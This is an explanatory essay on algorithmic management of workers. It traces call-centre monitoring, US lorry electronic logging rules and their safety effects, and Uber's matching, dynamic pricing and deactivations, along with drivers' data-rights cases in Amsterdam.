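# How software control of workers spread from weakly regulated work to mainstream institutions, and what this suggests about AI agents

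## Control by software and how it spreads between workplaces

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a human manager's job, such as assigning, monitoring and judging work, and rewarding or punishing workers. Examples include a ride-hailing app that picks a driver for each passenger and a handheld scanner that times a warehouse worker from shelf to shelf. Researchers have found the same kind of control in shops, hotels, call centres, banks, consultancies and police forces.

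Writers disagree about how software control of workers reached mainstream institutions. Some argue that governments and employers try harsh technology first on people with little power, then extend it to everyone else. Others see software control as the latest stage of a century of industrial management, with the app companies as one branch among several. The disagreement matters in practice because companies are now adopting AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little human direction between steps. If software control did spread from the least regulated work, what happens in the places that adopt agents under the fewest rules may be an early sign of what other workplaces will get.

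### Three functions and six techniques

*Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term "algorithmic management" for "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the institutional devices that support them in practice. The paper draws on interviews with 21 drivers and 12 passengers of the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, and compares three features of the apps to three jobs of a human manager. Matching drivers with passengers corresponds to making decisions, the live map of high-fare areas to supplying information, and the star ratings and acceptance rates to evaluating staff. The fieldwork covered only ride-hailing, but the concept included conventional employees from the start. The paper opens by listing subway engineers, warehouse workers, Starbucks baristas and UPS delivery drivers among the people whose work algorithms already organised.

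*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews the research that followed and sorts it under three functions of control taken from a 1979 book by Richard Edwards. Direction means specifying what people must do, in what order, by when and how accurately. Evaluation means reviewing the work to correct mistakes and find poor performers. Discipline means punishing and rewarding people so that they comply. The review identifies two techniques under each function.

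Employers use software to direct workers by recommending actions and by restricting what workers can see or do. At one telecommunications company, a machine-learning system recommended which customers the sales staff should approach. The staff could not see the reasons, and the advice often conflicted with their judgment about which customers would bring them commissions, so they only pretended to follow it. The company eventually fired many of them. Some food-delivery platforms used restriction, letting couriers choose only from the shifts and orders on their screens, without knowing what the platform had left out.

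Evaluation works through recording and rating. The parcel company UPS calculated that saving one minute per driver per day was worth almost $15 million, which helps explain why employers want such detailed records. Rating turns records and opinions into a score. One firm gave each contractor a single "kharma" number, based on ratings by managers, peers and clients and on how well the contractor kept to budgets and deadlines. Contractors with high numbers got better access to new projects. Some ratings are forecasts, as when a consulting firm scored its own staff on how likely they were to quit.

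The two ways to discipline workers are to replace them and to reward them. The freelance marketplace Upwork closed the accounts of people who kept submitting proposals but never won a project. This is called deactivation, and it is in effect a dismissal. Rewards can be extra work, higher pay or points in a game. One sales office ran a basketball contest on large screens, in which a deal from a warm lead counted as a "layup" and one from a cold call as a "jump shot".

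Older forms of control had the same three functions. An assembly line directs workers by setting the pace, and a bureaucracy directs them through job descriptions and rules. According to Kellogg and colleagues, algorithms are new in that they take in more kinds of data, respond immediately, change with the behaviour of several parties, and are hard for workers to understand. A scanner score, for example, arrives during the shift, whereas a bureaucratic appraisal may arrive months after the work.

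### How much is left to human managers

Wood's *Algorithmic Management* (2021), a working paper for the European Commission's research centre, adapts a scale that automotive engineers made for self-driving cars to describe how far software automates management. At the low end, software assists managers. For example, the scheduling software Percolata can assign shop workers' shifts automatically, but many store managers used only its sales forecasts and wrote the rota themselves. Wood reserves the term "algorithmic management" for systems that combine directing, evaluating and disciplining workers, and divides these into three levels.

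In conditional automation, the system needs a human at certain moments, such as when a warehouse scanner flags a slow worker and a supervisor goes to speak to them. In high automation, the system can run without human intervention, though a manager can still step in. In Berlin, for example, the food-delivery company Deliveroo let its best-ranked riders book shifts from 11 a.m. on Mondays, the next group from 1 p.m. and the lowest from 5 p.m., when the good shifts might be gone. In full automation, a manager would be unable to intervene. An example would be an account closure that nobody at the company could reverse. Wood knew of no such system in 2021 and doubted that one would be practical without artificial general intelligence.

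It is often hard to tell from outside which level a system has reached. Many researchers cited Uber as a company that deactivated drivers automatically, but when former drivers from the UK brought a legal claim, Uber said its staff had reviewed the deactivations by hand. Human review, a requirement that a person examine an automated decision before or after it takes effect, can also be a formality. British and European data regulators therefore ask whether the reviewer has the authority to override the system's recommendation and actually weighs other evidence.

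### A checklist for weak regulation

"Weakly regulated" is a loose phrase, and almost any sector fits it if one looks only at the rules that are missing. It becomes more useful as a list of specific protections that a given group of people either has or lacks:

- Employee status. Uber and Lyft drivers in the study by Lee and colleagues were independent contractors, which in most countries puts a person outside much of employment law.
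- Minimum pay, including for time spent waiting or searching for work. Most tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, paid the equivalent of one or two dollars an hour in the research that Kellogg and colleagues reviewed.
- Protection from dismissal, with reasons and an appeal. Uber drivers who lost their accounts over low ratings could ask the company to look again, according to Wood, but had no right of appeal.
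- Consultation before the employer brings in a new system. Swedish law obliges employers to consult unions before any major change that affects working conditions.
- Data rights, including human review. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing.

A group of workers may have some of these protections and lack others. A warehouse employee, for example, may have a contract and a minimum wage but no say over the scanner. Country matters as much as sector. A later review of the field, also titled *Algorithmic Management*, reports that German works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees inside a firm, have significantly influenced such systems in several industries, but could be powerless where few workers belonged to unions. So the fourth item needs checking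 in practice as well as on paper.

### Four carriers

Software vendors are the most obvious way for a practice to spread from one sector to another. Once a vendor has built a feature for one client, it can offer that feature to others at little cost. Wood describes the use of Kronos, a scheduling system that combines staff records with data on customer traffic and the weather, at the clothing chains Forever 21 and Century 21. Wood also reports that about 40 retailers had adopted Percolata.

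A practice can also spread through contractors. Amazon installed cameras in vans belonging to some of the outside firms that deliver its parcels, which extended its methods to drivers who worked for other companies. The cameras watch for 16 kinds of unsafe behaviour, including yawning, and send footage to managers.

Imitation of a leading firm is harder to see, and it can happen whether or not the practice works. In *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of a 1983 sociology article, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argued that organisations in the same field grow alike for three reasons: pressure from the state and others they depend on, copying when they are uncertain, and shared professional norms. On this account, a hospital or bank unsure how to manage remote staff might adopt what a well-known technology company does simply because that looks like the accepted answer.

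Finally, software control can spread through laws and funding conditions. A public body that pays only for electronically logged visits would in effect oblige every provider to log them, whether or not the provider wanted to. Laws can also spread limits on this control. Wood suggests that Article 22 is part of the reason human managers still have a place in European systems.

### Two accounts of where the practices come from

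The political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who studies technology in American welfare offices, made an early version of the first account in an article titled "Want to Predict the Future of Surveillance? Ask Poor Communities". Michigan Radio (2014) reported one of its examples, the electronic cards on which Americans receive food benefits. A woman told Eubanks that the cards were great, except that social services used them "as a tracking device". *Automating Inequality* (Eubanks, 2018) extended the argument to automated decisions. Indiana denied a million applications for healthcare, food stamps and cash benefits in three years, after a new computer system began to treat any mistake as a "failure to cooperate". In an interview with CityLab (2018), Eubanks traced this attitude to something older than computers, the division of the poor into those who could not work and those whom officials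 suspected of shirking.

The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow turned the idea into a general rule, the "shitty technology adoption curve". An early version appeared in Boing Boing (2019), in a note on a short story by Doctorow about facial recognition. Under this rule, bad technological ideas first affect poor and powerless people, then spread to everyone else after being refined and normalised. Doctorow has since listed the affected groups in order on the blog Pluralistic: first asylum seekers, prisoners and parolees, then children, benefit claimants and mental patients, then blue-collar workers, and then white-collar workers.

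Powerful people get results when they complain, so a vendor or employer with an unpleasant product first uses it on people whose complaints go nowhere. It fixes the worst faults there while the rest of society gets used to seeing the product. Pluralistic's *The future of Amazon coders is the present of Amazon warehouse workers* (2025) applies this argument to Amazon. Doctorow predicts there that the company's programmers will get the monitoring that its warehouse staff and drivers already have, because only scarcity has protected programmers and layoffs are reducing that scarcity.

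That example shows that the curve depends on how much power people have, which overlaps with regulation but is not the same thing. Programmers in the United States are mostly not in unions and had no special legal protection from the monitoring. By Doctorow's own account, they avoided it because they were expensive to replace. Prisoners and benefit claimants live under many rules, but few of those rules protect them from the technology.

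The second account starts from the factory. In the early twentieth century Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, timed workers with a stopwatch and prescribed their movements, a method he called scientific management. In *From Taylorism to Algorithmic Management*, Uma Rani and Morgan Williams of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, argue that many of today's tools continue the surveillance that began there. They say information technology and the internet accelerated the trend, particularly in car manufacturing and call centres. They draw on case studies from six sectors in seven countries, including India, Italy and South Africa. They accept that big data and cloud computing let firms collect far more information about each worker than before, but they attribute much of the difference between workplaces to managers' choices and to institutions. They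 report that similar technology had widely varying results, and that data protection law and collective bargaining could prevent the exploitative uses.

This longer history fits the account by Kellogg and colleagues, in which algorithmic procedures became prominent alongside the mainframe computers of the 1950s and were widespread in workplaces by the 1980s. The platforms may still have contributed particular techniques. A 2019 explainer by Alexandra Mateescu and Aiha Nguyen for the research institute Data & Society credits gig economy companies with developing customer ratings and automated "nudges", as quoted in P2P Foundation's *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*.

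The two accounts partly overlap. In Pluralistic's *Bossware is unfair (in the legal sense, too)*, Doctorow describes the software that monitors gig workers as a Taylorist with a measuring tool inside the worker's phone. ("Bossware" means software or devices that record employees' activity, location, communications or bodies for the employer.) But the accounts differ on the cause. For Eubanks and Doctorow, the weakness of the first targets helps explain why everyone else gets the technology later. If the continuity account is right, a practice could appear in a car plant or a bank regardless of what happened to couriers or claimants.

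### What would count as evidence of migration

In the strict sense, a practice migrates when an identifiable carrier brings it into a new sector. Two employers with similar problems and similar computers can also invent similar practices separately. Three kinds of evidence help distinguish migration from separate invention.

A practice cannot have spread from weakly regulated work if it existed in well-protected work first. But an earlier date among couriers proves little by itself, partly because research has covered workplaces unevenly. Wood noted in 2021 that nobody had yet done large representative research on algorithmic management and that much of the evidence consisted of case studies of platforms. The later review, *Algorithmic Management*, found that research outside the platforms was still largely confined to warehouses. A practice may therefore seem to have begun on the platforms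 because researchers looked there.

A shared vendor or design is better evidence of spread, though it can mislead about the direction. Wood's sources describe Motorola handheld scanners in Amazon's warehouses and Motorola wearable scanners in British supermarket warehouses. The companies had a common supplier, but neither necessarily learned anything from the other. Similarly, Lee and colleagues point out that ride-hailing shares the five-star rating with online reviews of products and businesses. A hotel that judges its staff by guests' reviews and an app that judges drivers by stars may both have taken the idea from online shopping.

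Documented copying is stronger evidence that a practice spread between workplaces than dates or a common vendor. The evidence might be a contract that requires the practice, a tender that names another organisation's system as the model, a vendor's sales material that cites an earlier client, or a manager's statement of where the idea came from. Such documents are probably scarce, since companies have little reason to publish them, so many claims of migration will have to rest on dates plus a common vendor. Those two together make a reasonable case, but dates and a similarity between practices are not enough.

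## Call centres and lorries: monitoring before the apps

Employers in call centres and long-distance haulage monitored workers electronically before ride-hailing apps existed, so the two industries are a good test of the idea that the platforms came first. Call-centre employers chose to monitor their workers, while in the United States a federal rule required nearly all long-distance lorry drivers to use a recording device from December 2017.

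### What a call centre records

An automatic call distributor is a computer that passes each incoming call to a free member of staff. It must track who is busy, who is waiting and who is on a break, so it produces a detailed record of everyone's work as a by-product. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987), a study for the US Congress, lists what these systems stored about every call, including how many seconds passed before the employee picked up, how often they put the caller on hold, and when the call ended. A supervisor's screen showed what each person was doing and for how long. The study adapted its example screens from a 1982 user's guide, so supervisors could monitor staff live more than 25 years before Uber was founded.

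The usual target is handling time, the time an employee spends talking to a customer plus the time spent afterwards on related work, such as updating the file. One of the example reports shows that Susannah averaged 120 seconds a call and Bill 54, but not whether Susannah's callers had harder problems. Targets could also be arbitrary. The head office of one travel company divided the revenue it wanted by the average value of a sale to get a target of 50 transactions per agent per week, far more than its agents had been completing.

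Counting could not show whether an employee was polite or gave correct answers, so supervisors also listened in. By 1987, American telephone companies had been doing this for more than 80 years. Older equipment revealed the listener with a click or a drop in volume, but most of the newer equipment was silent. Operators complained that the time target pushed them to hurry customers, while the listener expected them to be courteous. At one mail-order firm, staff turnover rose to 80% after managers introduced monitoring. The firm eventually scrapped the system and set new targets that allowed for slow computers and busy periods.

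*Artificial intelligence at work* (Woodcock, 2022) describes two further techniques, based on fieldwork in a British call centre. Managers scripted the calls, which left workers less say in how they spoke to customers. They also kept recordings, so that "every mistake could be punishable in the future".

In the 1990s academics argued about how complete this control was. Some called the call centre an "electronic panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching. Phil Taylor and Peter Bain, whom Woodcock quotes, replied in 1999 that human supervisors still had to act on the data, because no electronic system could call an agent in for coaching or point out what was wrong with the agent's side of a conversation.

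### Early estimates

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that American employers used computer statistics to evaluate about 6 million office workers, but warned that no reliable figures existed. Most of the estimate came from the privacy scholar Alan Westin, who judged that 20 to 35% of clerical staff, or 4 to 6 million people, were monitored this way. Professional, technical and managerial staff might add another million or two. The surveys behind these estimates disagreed widely, so the 6 million is best read as an order of magnitude. In one survey, 80 to 90% of 110 organisations collected individual figures on at least some staff, and about three-quarters of those used them to evaluate individuals. In another, only 18% of 45 large New York firms used electronic monitoring for individual evaluations.

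By 1994, about 20 million American workers, or roughly one in seven, were electronically tracked, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. The essay compares this with 6 million in 1987, but describes those 6 million as people watched mostly by camera or audio recorder, which is not what the earlier study counted. The two numbers are therefore a poor guide to how fast monitoring grew.

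Most of these workers did routine clerical jobs. A disproportionate number were women, and many minority women held the low-skilled jobs. Less than 20% of office workers belonged to unions, and no American law required employers to monitor fairly or to consult staff about work standards. Although these clerks were employees, they lacked consultation and rights over their data, two of the protections whose absence defines a weakly regulated sector. In Norway, Sweden and West Germany, where workers had more say, employers generally measured groups rather than individuals, though Swedish employers occasionally measured individual temporary workers who were outside the unions.

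Telephone operators fit this pattern less well. AT&T's operators had a union, the Communications Workers of America, yet supervisors listened in on most of the country's 226,000 operators and service representatives. In 1982 the company and the union tried running an office of 100 operators in Tempe, Arizona, without individual timing or secret listening, and let the operators take over most of the supervision. The office's average time per call matched or beat that of conventional offices, and it had fewer customer complaints and less absence. AT&T closed it soon after the company's break-up, for unrelated reasons. One office is weak evidence, but it suggests that employers could choose how to use the technology.

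### Software that listens to every call

A supervisor has time to hear only a few of each employee's calls. Software that transcribes speech or analyses voices can apply the same checklist to all of them. The company Cogito sells a version that works during the call. According to The New York Review of Books, a box on the worker's screen flashes if they talk too fast, talk over the customer or pause too long. Cogito advertises this as "empathy at scale", though a worker could presumably avoid these warnings without being any kinder.

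This overturns half of what Taylor and Bain said in 1999. A system can now point out faults in a conversation while it is still going on. It also blurs the old division of labour, in which the computer measured quantity and a person judged quality, because courtesy is now measured for every employee on every shift.

Scoring every call could also make selective discipline easier. In the 1980s the Office of Technology Assessment heard stories from one government agency about a supervisor who listened to certain workers almost constantly, to collect enough mistakes to discipline them. This took a lot of the supervisor's time, whereas an employer that scores every call already has a record of everyone's mistakes and can use it whenever it chooses. But a complete record might also protect a worker whose supervisor happened to hear the one bad call of the week, provided the worker can see the record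 and challenge it.

The UC Berkeley Labor Center's *35 Years Under Electronic Monitoring and Still Waiting for Worker Rights* reports that the 1987 study recommended a "wait and see" approach because there was too little data to justify regulation, and that later research found that electronic monitoring does increase stress. According to The New York Review of Books, business professors at Cornell and McMaster universities surveyed call centres and found that monitoring caused as much stress as abusive customers did.

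### A safety record becomes a management tool

American lorry drivers may drive only a limited number of hours, because tired drivers are dangerous. They used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. An electronic logging device connects to the engine and records driving time automatically. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US agency for lorry and bus safety, made these devices compulsory through its rule *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015).

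The agency's 2010 rule was narrower. It would have required recorders only at firms that broke an hours regulation in at least 10% of the records checked, which the agency expected to be about 2,800 firms in the first year. In 2011 the agency proposed extending the requirement to most of the industry. Meanwhile, an association of drivers who own or lease their lorries had challenged the 2010 rule in court. The court struck it down because the agency had not dealt with the risk that firms would use the devices to harass drivers. Congress then passed a transport act that required the devices, and the agency included protections against harassment in its 2015 rule.

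The rule requires the device to record only the time, mileage, engine hours and location when the driver changes status, when the engine starts or stops, and every hour while the lorry is moving. The location need only be accurate to about a mile, and real-time tracking is not required. Drivers can see their own records, and nobody can erase the original entry. The protection against harassment is narrow, however. It applies when a firm uses the device to push a driver into breaking the hours limits or driving while ill or exhausted. It does not cover a firm that uses the same equipment to rank its drivers by speed or fuel consumption.

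Many firms did go further. Karen Levy, a sociologist and lawyer at Cornell University, writes in *Labor Under Many Eyes* that logging is often one module of a "fleet management system", which also reports speed, fuel use and departures from the recommended route, and may include a camera that checks the driver's eyelids for signs of tiredness. She compares the rule to an order that every worker get a phone that makes calls. Almost every phone on sale does far more, so the order would in effect require a smartphone. Once a firm has paid for the equipment, it has little reason not to use the other features. Dispatchers can then use the data to dispute what drivers say about the road or how tired they are.

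Levy calls this "surveillance interoperability": the government, employers and outside companies have different aims but can all use the same apparatus. Insurers and firms that sell parking reservations also want the data. Large haulage firms supported the rule partly because they could afford it more easily than small competitors and learn more from the data. Regulators discussed limiting how others could reuse the records, but the idea failed. Regulators also knew that many firms would buy the fuller systems, and based some of their cost-benefit calculations on those systems.

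In those calculations, reduced paperwork accounted for about $2.4 billion of the roughly $3.0 billion in expected annual benefits. FMCSA also expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, but it valued the reduction in crashes at less than $0.6 billion. The expected costs were about $1.8 billion, so the safety gains alone would not have covered them.

### Hours, speeding and crashes after the rule

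In *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (2021), Scott, Balthrop and Miller tested whether the rule made the roads safer. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a group that the rule barely affected. Many of the largest haulage firms had installed the devices years earlier, so they used eight of these firms as the comparison group. Anything that affected all firms alike, such as bad weather, should cancel out. The data covered 4 million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018.

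Drivers obeyed the hours limits more after the rule. Firms with a single lorry had 43% fewer hours violations, according to *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, the University of Arkansas' summary of the study. But they had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely. Crashes at small firms did not fall relative to those at large firms, and may have risen.

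The three researchers gave the raw figures in an earlier MHL News article, *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*. Inspectors found deliberate hours violations in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators before the rule, and in 6.0% after strict enforcement began in April 2018. Between comparable periods of 2017 and 2018, these drivers' unsafe-driving violations rose from 248 to 356 a week, and their weekly crashes rose by 11.6%. Crashes at large firms fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance.

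The likely explanation is pay. Most of these drivers are paid by how much they haul, so a driver who can no longer work past the limit can protect their income by driving faster. The device recorded hours but not speed, and some drivers seem to have switched from breaking the hours rules to speeding, which criminologists call offence displacement.

Steve Bryan, head of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, a trade press report, Bryan compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after and found that speeding violations had fallen dramatically industry-wide. That comparison counts the first months of the rule as "before", and compares a period that includes winter with one that runs from spring to autumn. An industry total can also fall while the figure for small firms rises.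 Scott and colleagues' study is better designed, but its result for crashes is less certain than its result for hours. Its data also end less than nine months after the rule took effect, and small firms may have adjusted since.

### Which way the practices spread

Call centres were already timing each task, displaying each worker's status and comparing individuals' statistics in the 1980s, so platforms did not invent software control. Woodcock argues that electronic surveillance and outsourcing in call centres laid the basis for how platforms organise work. This is plausible, but the argument rests on similarities between the systems, which are not enough to show that the methods spread from one to the other. According to Woodcock, food-delivery platforms did make one change, removing the layer of supervisors that call centres had always needed.

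Evidence is mixed for the broader claim that control reaches people with little power first. The claim fits poorly protected clerks but not unionised telephone operators. In haulage the order was partly reversed, since the big fleets had the devices first and many owner-operators got them last. In Phenomenal World's interview *Cyborg Trucking* (2022), Levy says one could even see lorry drivers as catching up with other low-wage workers, because their mobility had kept them out of a supervisor's sight. By then they had lost other protections. Union membership in the industry fell from about 60% in the early 1970s to 25% in the 1990s, and federal overtime law does not cover lorry drivers.

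The law spread the devices from the large fleets to the small firms. This is the clearest case of a carrier so far, because the rule specifies the practice, the date and the people it covers. It also made the fuller management systems easier to buy, although it did not require them.

Laws can also restrict monitoring, but a local restriction may not last. In 1983 West Virginia began requiring a beep on the line whenever a supervisor listened to a call. The Office of Technology Assessment found evidence that productivity and customer satisfaction stayed high while the law was in force. But AT&T threatened to build a new credit management centre in another state, and West Virginia repealed the law in 1986. American haulage firms could not avoid the federal logging rule by moving to another state.

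## Uber and the delivery apps: managing people who are not employees

Labour platforms, which match workers with customers through an app, gave software much of the work that supervisors still did in call centres. They usually treated the workers as self-employed. Uber is unusually well documented because its drivers have taken it to court and obtained their own records.

### One trip, from offer to payment

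Uber's software starts a trip by matching a driver with a passenger. This is a form of direction, because it determines which jobs the driver can take. According to the compliance firm ComplyCloud, the software groups nearby drivers and passengers into a batch and looks for the best set of pairs. A passenger may not get the nearest car if another pairing works better for the batch as a whole.

The chosen driver gets an offer on the phone and has only seconds to accept it. The app does not show what the passenger is paying. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study of British drivers, reports that Uber also bars drivers from asking. The British union federation TUC (2026) says that workers on dynamic pay sometimes cannot tell what they will earn when they have to decide.

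The software evaluates drivers by an acceptance rate, based on these decisions, and a cancellation rate, based on trips they accept and then drop. One driver told the Oxford researchers about getting no offers after rejecting two: "Is the system trying to ignore me?" A driver who worries about this may accept a bad trip even if the software doesn't punish refusals.

Uber continues to evaluate drivers once they are on the road. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, by the Reuters journalist Toby Sterling, reports that Uber's systems treated needless detours that raise the fare as possible fraud, along with trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete. After each trip the passenger rates the driver out of five stars, so Uber gets an opinion of the driver's work without paying a supervisor. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Uber to show drivers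 their ratings for individual trips without identifying the passengers, according to *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*, by the drivers' union ADCU.

Uber used to base fares on time and distance and keep a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In 2023 it brought "dynamic pricing" to the UK. Its software now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the location, the time, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors that Uber has not disclosed. Uber can use pay to direct drivers, since a higher offer may draw them to a place they would otherwise avoid.

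Bonuses count as discipline because they are rewards. *The House Always Wins*, by the law professor Veena Dubal, describes a driver called Domingo who would get $100 from Uber for completing 96 rides. In some weeks Uber offered him no bonus, although friends received one. The harshest discipline is deactivation, which can follow low ratings or suspected fraud and immediately stops the driver's income from Uber.

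Delivery apps use the same methods in different proportions. Deliveroo, for example, used its ranking of couriers to decide who could book the best shifts first. Binns and colleagues cite fieldwork which found that couriers for the food-delivery app Wolt experienced its management as less harsh than Uber's.

### What self-employed status removed

Uber drivers lacked most of the protections that define well-regulated work. In the United States, drivers could demand a wage floor, overtime pay and the right to organise a union if they were reclassified as employees, according to Equitable Growth's policy commentary *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability*. In the UK, Uber treated drivers as independent contractors until the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that they were "workers", an intermediate status that entitles them to the minimum wage. The court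 also upheld a tribunal's view that working time includes time spent logged in and available. Binns and colleagues report that Uber still pays drivers only for the drive to the passenger and the trip itself.

All this made new controls easy to try. An employer with too many people on a shift has to pay them to wait, but Uber could add drivers at almost no cost because the drivers bore the cost of idle time and fuel. Uber could also change the pay system without negotiating. One driver said they had all agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". Contractors who wrongly lost their accounts usually could not claim unfair dismissal, so a crude fraud rule or rating threshold carried little legal risk.

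Treating workers as self-employed probably shaped how the apps control them. A company that denies being an employer has a reason to avoid giving orders, and can get similar results with offers, ratings and bonuses. The Amsterdam District Court (2021) called this "modern employer authority" and held that the drivers' relationship with Uber had all the features of an employment contract, though Uber appealed.

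Data rights were the main exception in Europe, because the GDPR protects people whatever their employment status. A driver who could not bring a dismissal claim could still demand their personal data and challenge an automated decision. Drivers relied on these rights for years before the EU adopted its Platform Work Directive, which Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) calls the first EU law to protect gig workers from exploitation.

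### Different pay for the same trip

Software that sets pay trip by trip can also offer different drivers different sums for the same trip. Dubal (2023) named this practice in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, after several years of fieldwork among on-demand workers who were organising. The article defines it as the use of detailed data to produce "unpredictable, variable, and personalized hourly pay". "Discrimination" has the same sense as in "price discrimination", where a seller charges each customer as much as that customer will pay. Kala (2025), an economics paper, explains that drivers supply the data by revealing something about their preferences each time they log in, wait, or accept or reject a job.

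As an invented example, suppose a passenger will pay £20 for a trip, and the platform can offer a driver either £11 or £14. Driver A has accepted almost every offer, while driver B often rejects low ones. For each offer, the platform can estimate how likely each driver is to accept, then multiply that probability by the money it would keep.

| Driver | Offer | Chance of acceptance | Platform keeps | Expected gain |
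| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | £11 | 90% | £9 | £8.10 |
| A | £14 | 95% | £6 | £5.70 |
| B | £11 | 30% | £9 | £2.70 |
| B | £14 | 90% | £6 | £5.40 |

The platform gains most by offering A £11 and B £14. Under the old 25% commission, both would have received £15. A gets less than B for the same work because A's record suggests that A will accept less. The platform would also do better to offer the trip to A first, so it can combine decisions about who is offered a trip with decisions about pay.

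Public evidence that Uber pays less to drivers who would accept less is suggestive but incomplete. The American radio station WFDD (2023) reported that two brothers who drive for Uber sat in the same room with their apps open and saw nearly identical jobs, but the app offered one of them slightly more. They could only guess why. Binns and colleagues quote Uber's chief executive telling investors in 2024 that the company was targeting trips to drivers based on their preferences and behaviour, to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This confirms that Uber personalises offers, but it does not show that Uber uses personalisation to lower pay, since it could mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them.

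### What drivers' own records show

Binns and colleagues got around Uber's secrecy by using drivers' right to request their own data. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers use this right, collected records from 258 British drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber typically supplied 40 to 45 files per driver, with no number linking a payment to its trip, so the researchers matched payments to trips by timestamp. They asked drivers which questions mattered to them, then compared the periods before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing.

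Drivers' hourly pay depended on whether waiting time counted as work. From 2020 to 2024 it averaged £29.46 on Uber's definition, which excludes waiting, and £15.98 on the tribunal's, which includes it. Drivers paid for fuel, insurance and maintenance out of either figure. Adjusted for inflation, pay including waiting time fell about 14%, from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. On Uber's definition it fell only 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Most of the loss therefore came from longer unpaid waits. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

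Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, as the company said. But the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half. On others it lost money because it paid the driver more than the passenger paid. Uber tended to take the largest percentages from the most expensive trips, so it could earn more without raising its average percentage. Its revenue after drivers' pay rose 38%, from £8.47 per hour of driving in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24, though some of this may be inflation.

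Of 114 drivers with records for both the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The researchers note that a new algorithm at Shipt, a delivery app, had similarly mixed effects on workers' pay.

Pay also became harder to predict from experience. The researchers trained statistical models on each year's trips and tested them on the next year's. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score below zero is worse than guessing the average. The model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but the one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. The model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024. Pay still followed a pattern, but drivers had to learn a new one without the researchers' pooled data.

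These drivers volunteered from among about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to sign up. The study also had no comparison group, unlike the research on lorry drivers' logging devices. Drivers complained that Uber had recruited many newcomers, which would have lengthened waits under any pay system. The evidence on Uber's share of fares is therefore stronger than the evidence that dynamic pricing reduced hourly pay.

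The study also did not test whether Uber offers two drivers different sums for the same trip. Drivers whose pay held up had slightly higher acceptance rates, which does not fit well with the worked example, where the less choosy driver gets the lower offer. But accepting more trips also reduces waiting, and drivers who get good offers have more reason to accept them.

A Dutch lawsuit may force more disclosure. Stichting WIE International, a foundation representing drivers, argues in a summary of its claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, that Uber's automated pay-setting and trip allocation are illegal. Consultants hired by the foundation estimated that 66.7% of the British drivers in their data had lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data the share was 48%. These estimates are preliminary and come from one side of the dispute.

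### The Amsterdam rulings on human review

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, a ride-hailing company with an Indian parent. One involved four drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal, whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The drivers relied on Article 22 of the GDPR.

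Uber's defence cited its manual review, in which software looked for fraud using dozens of rules and two members of a risk team then had to agree before Uber closed an account. The lower court had accepted this as meaningful human involvement in 2021, as the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* explains.

The appeal court disagreed for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown that the staff reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act", a phrase quoted by Fountain Court Chambers. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or asked for their side. WageIndicator's case note *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or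 figures for cases in which staff spoke to a blocked driver before making a final decision.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an interview before closing the account. An interview was therefore enough, although two signatures without evidence of what the signatories had done were not. This is a fairly low bar, since a company could interview every driver and still almost never overrule its software.

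The other two cases concerned drivers' right to an explanation. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary, Metikoš (2023) reports that the court largely granted drivers' requests for information about matching, pricing and fraud scores. The companies had to disclose the factors behind a decision and roughly how much each counted, and could not withhold everything as a trade secret. But the court limited this right to fully automated decisions. Metikoš objects that people may also need an explanation when a human makes the final decision but relies heavily on an algorithm.

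The drivers did not get their answers immediately after winning. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the ruling in the case of two dismissed drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

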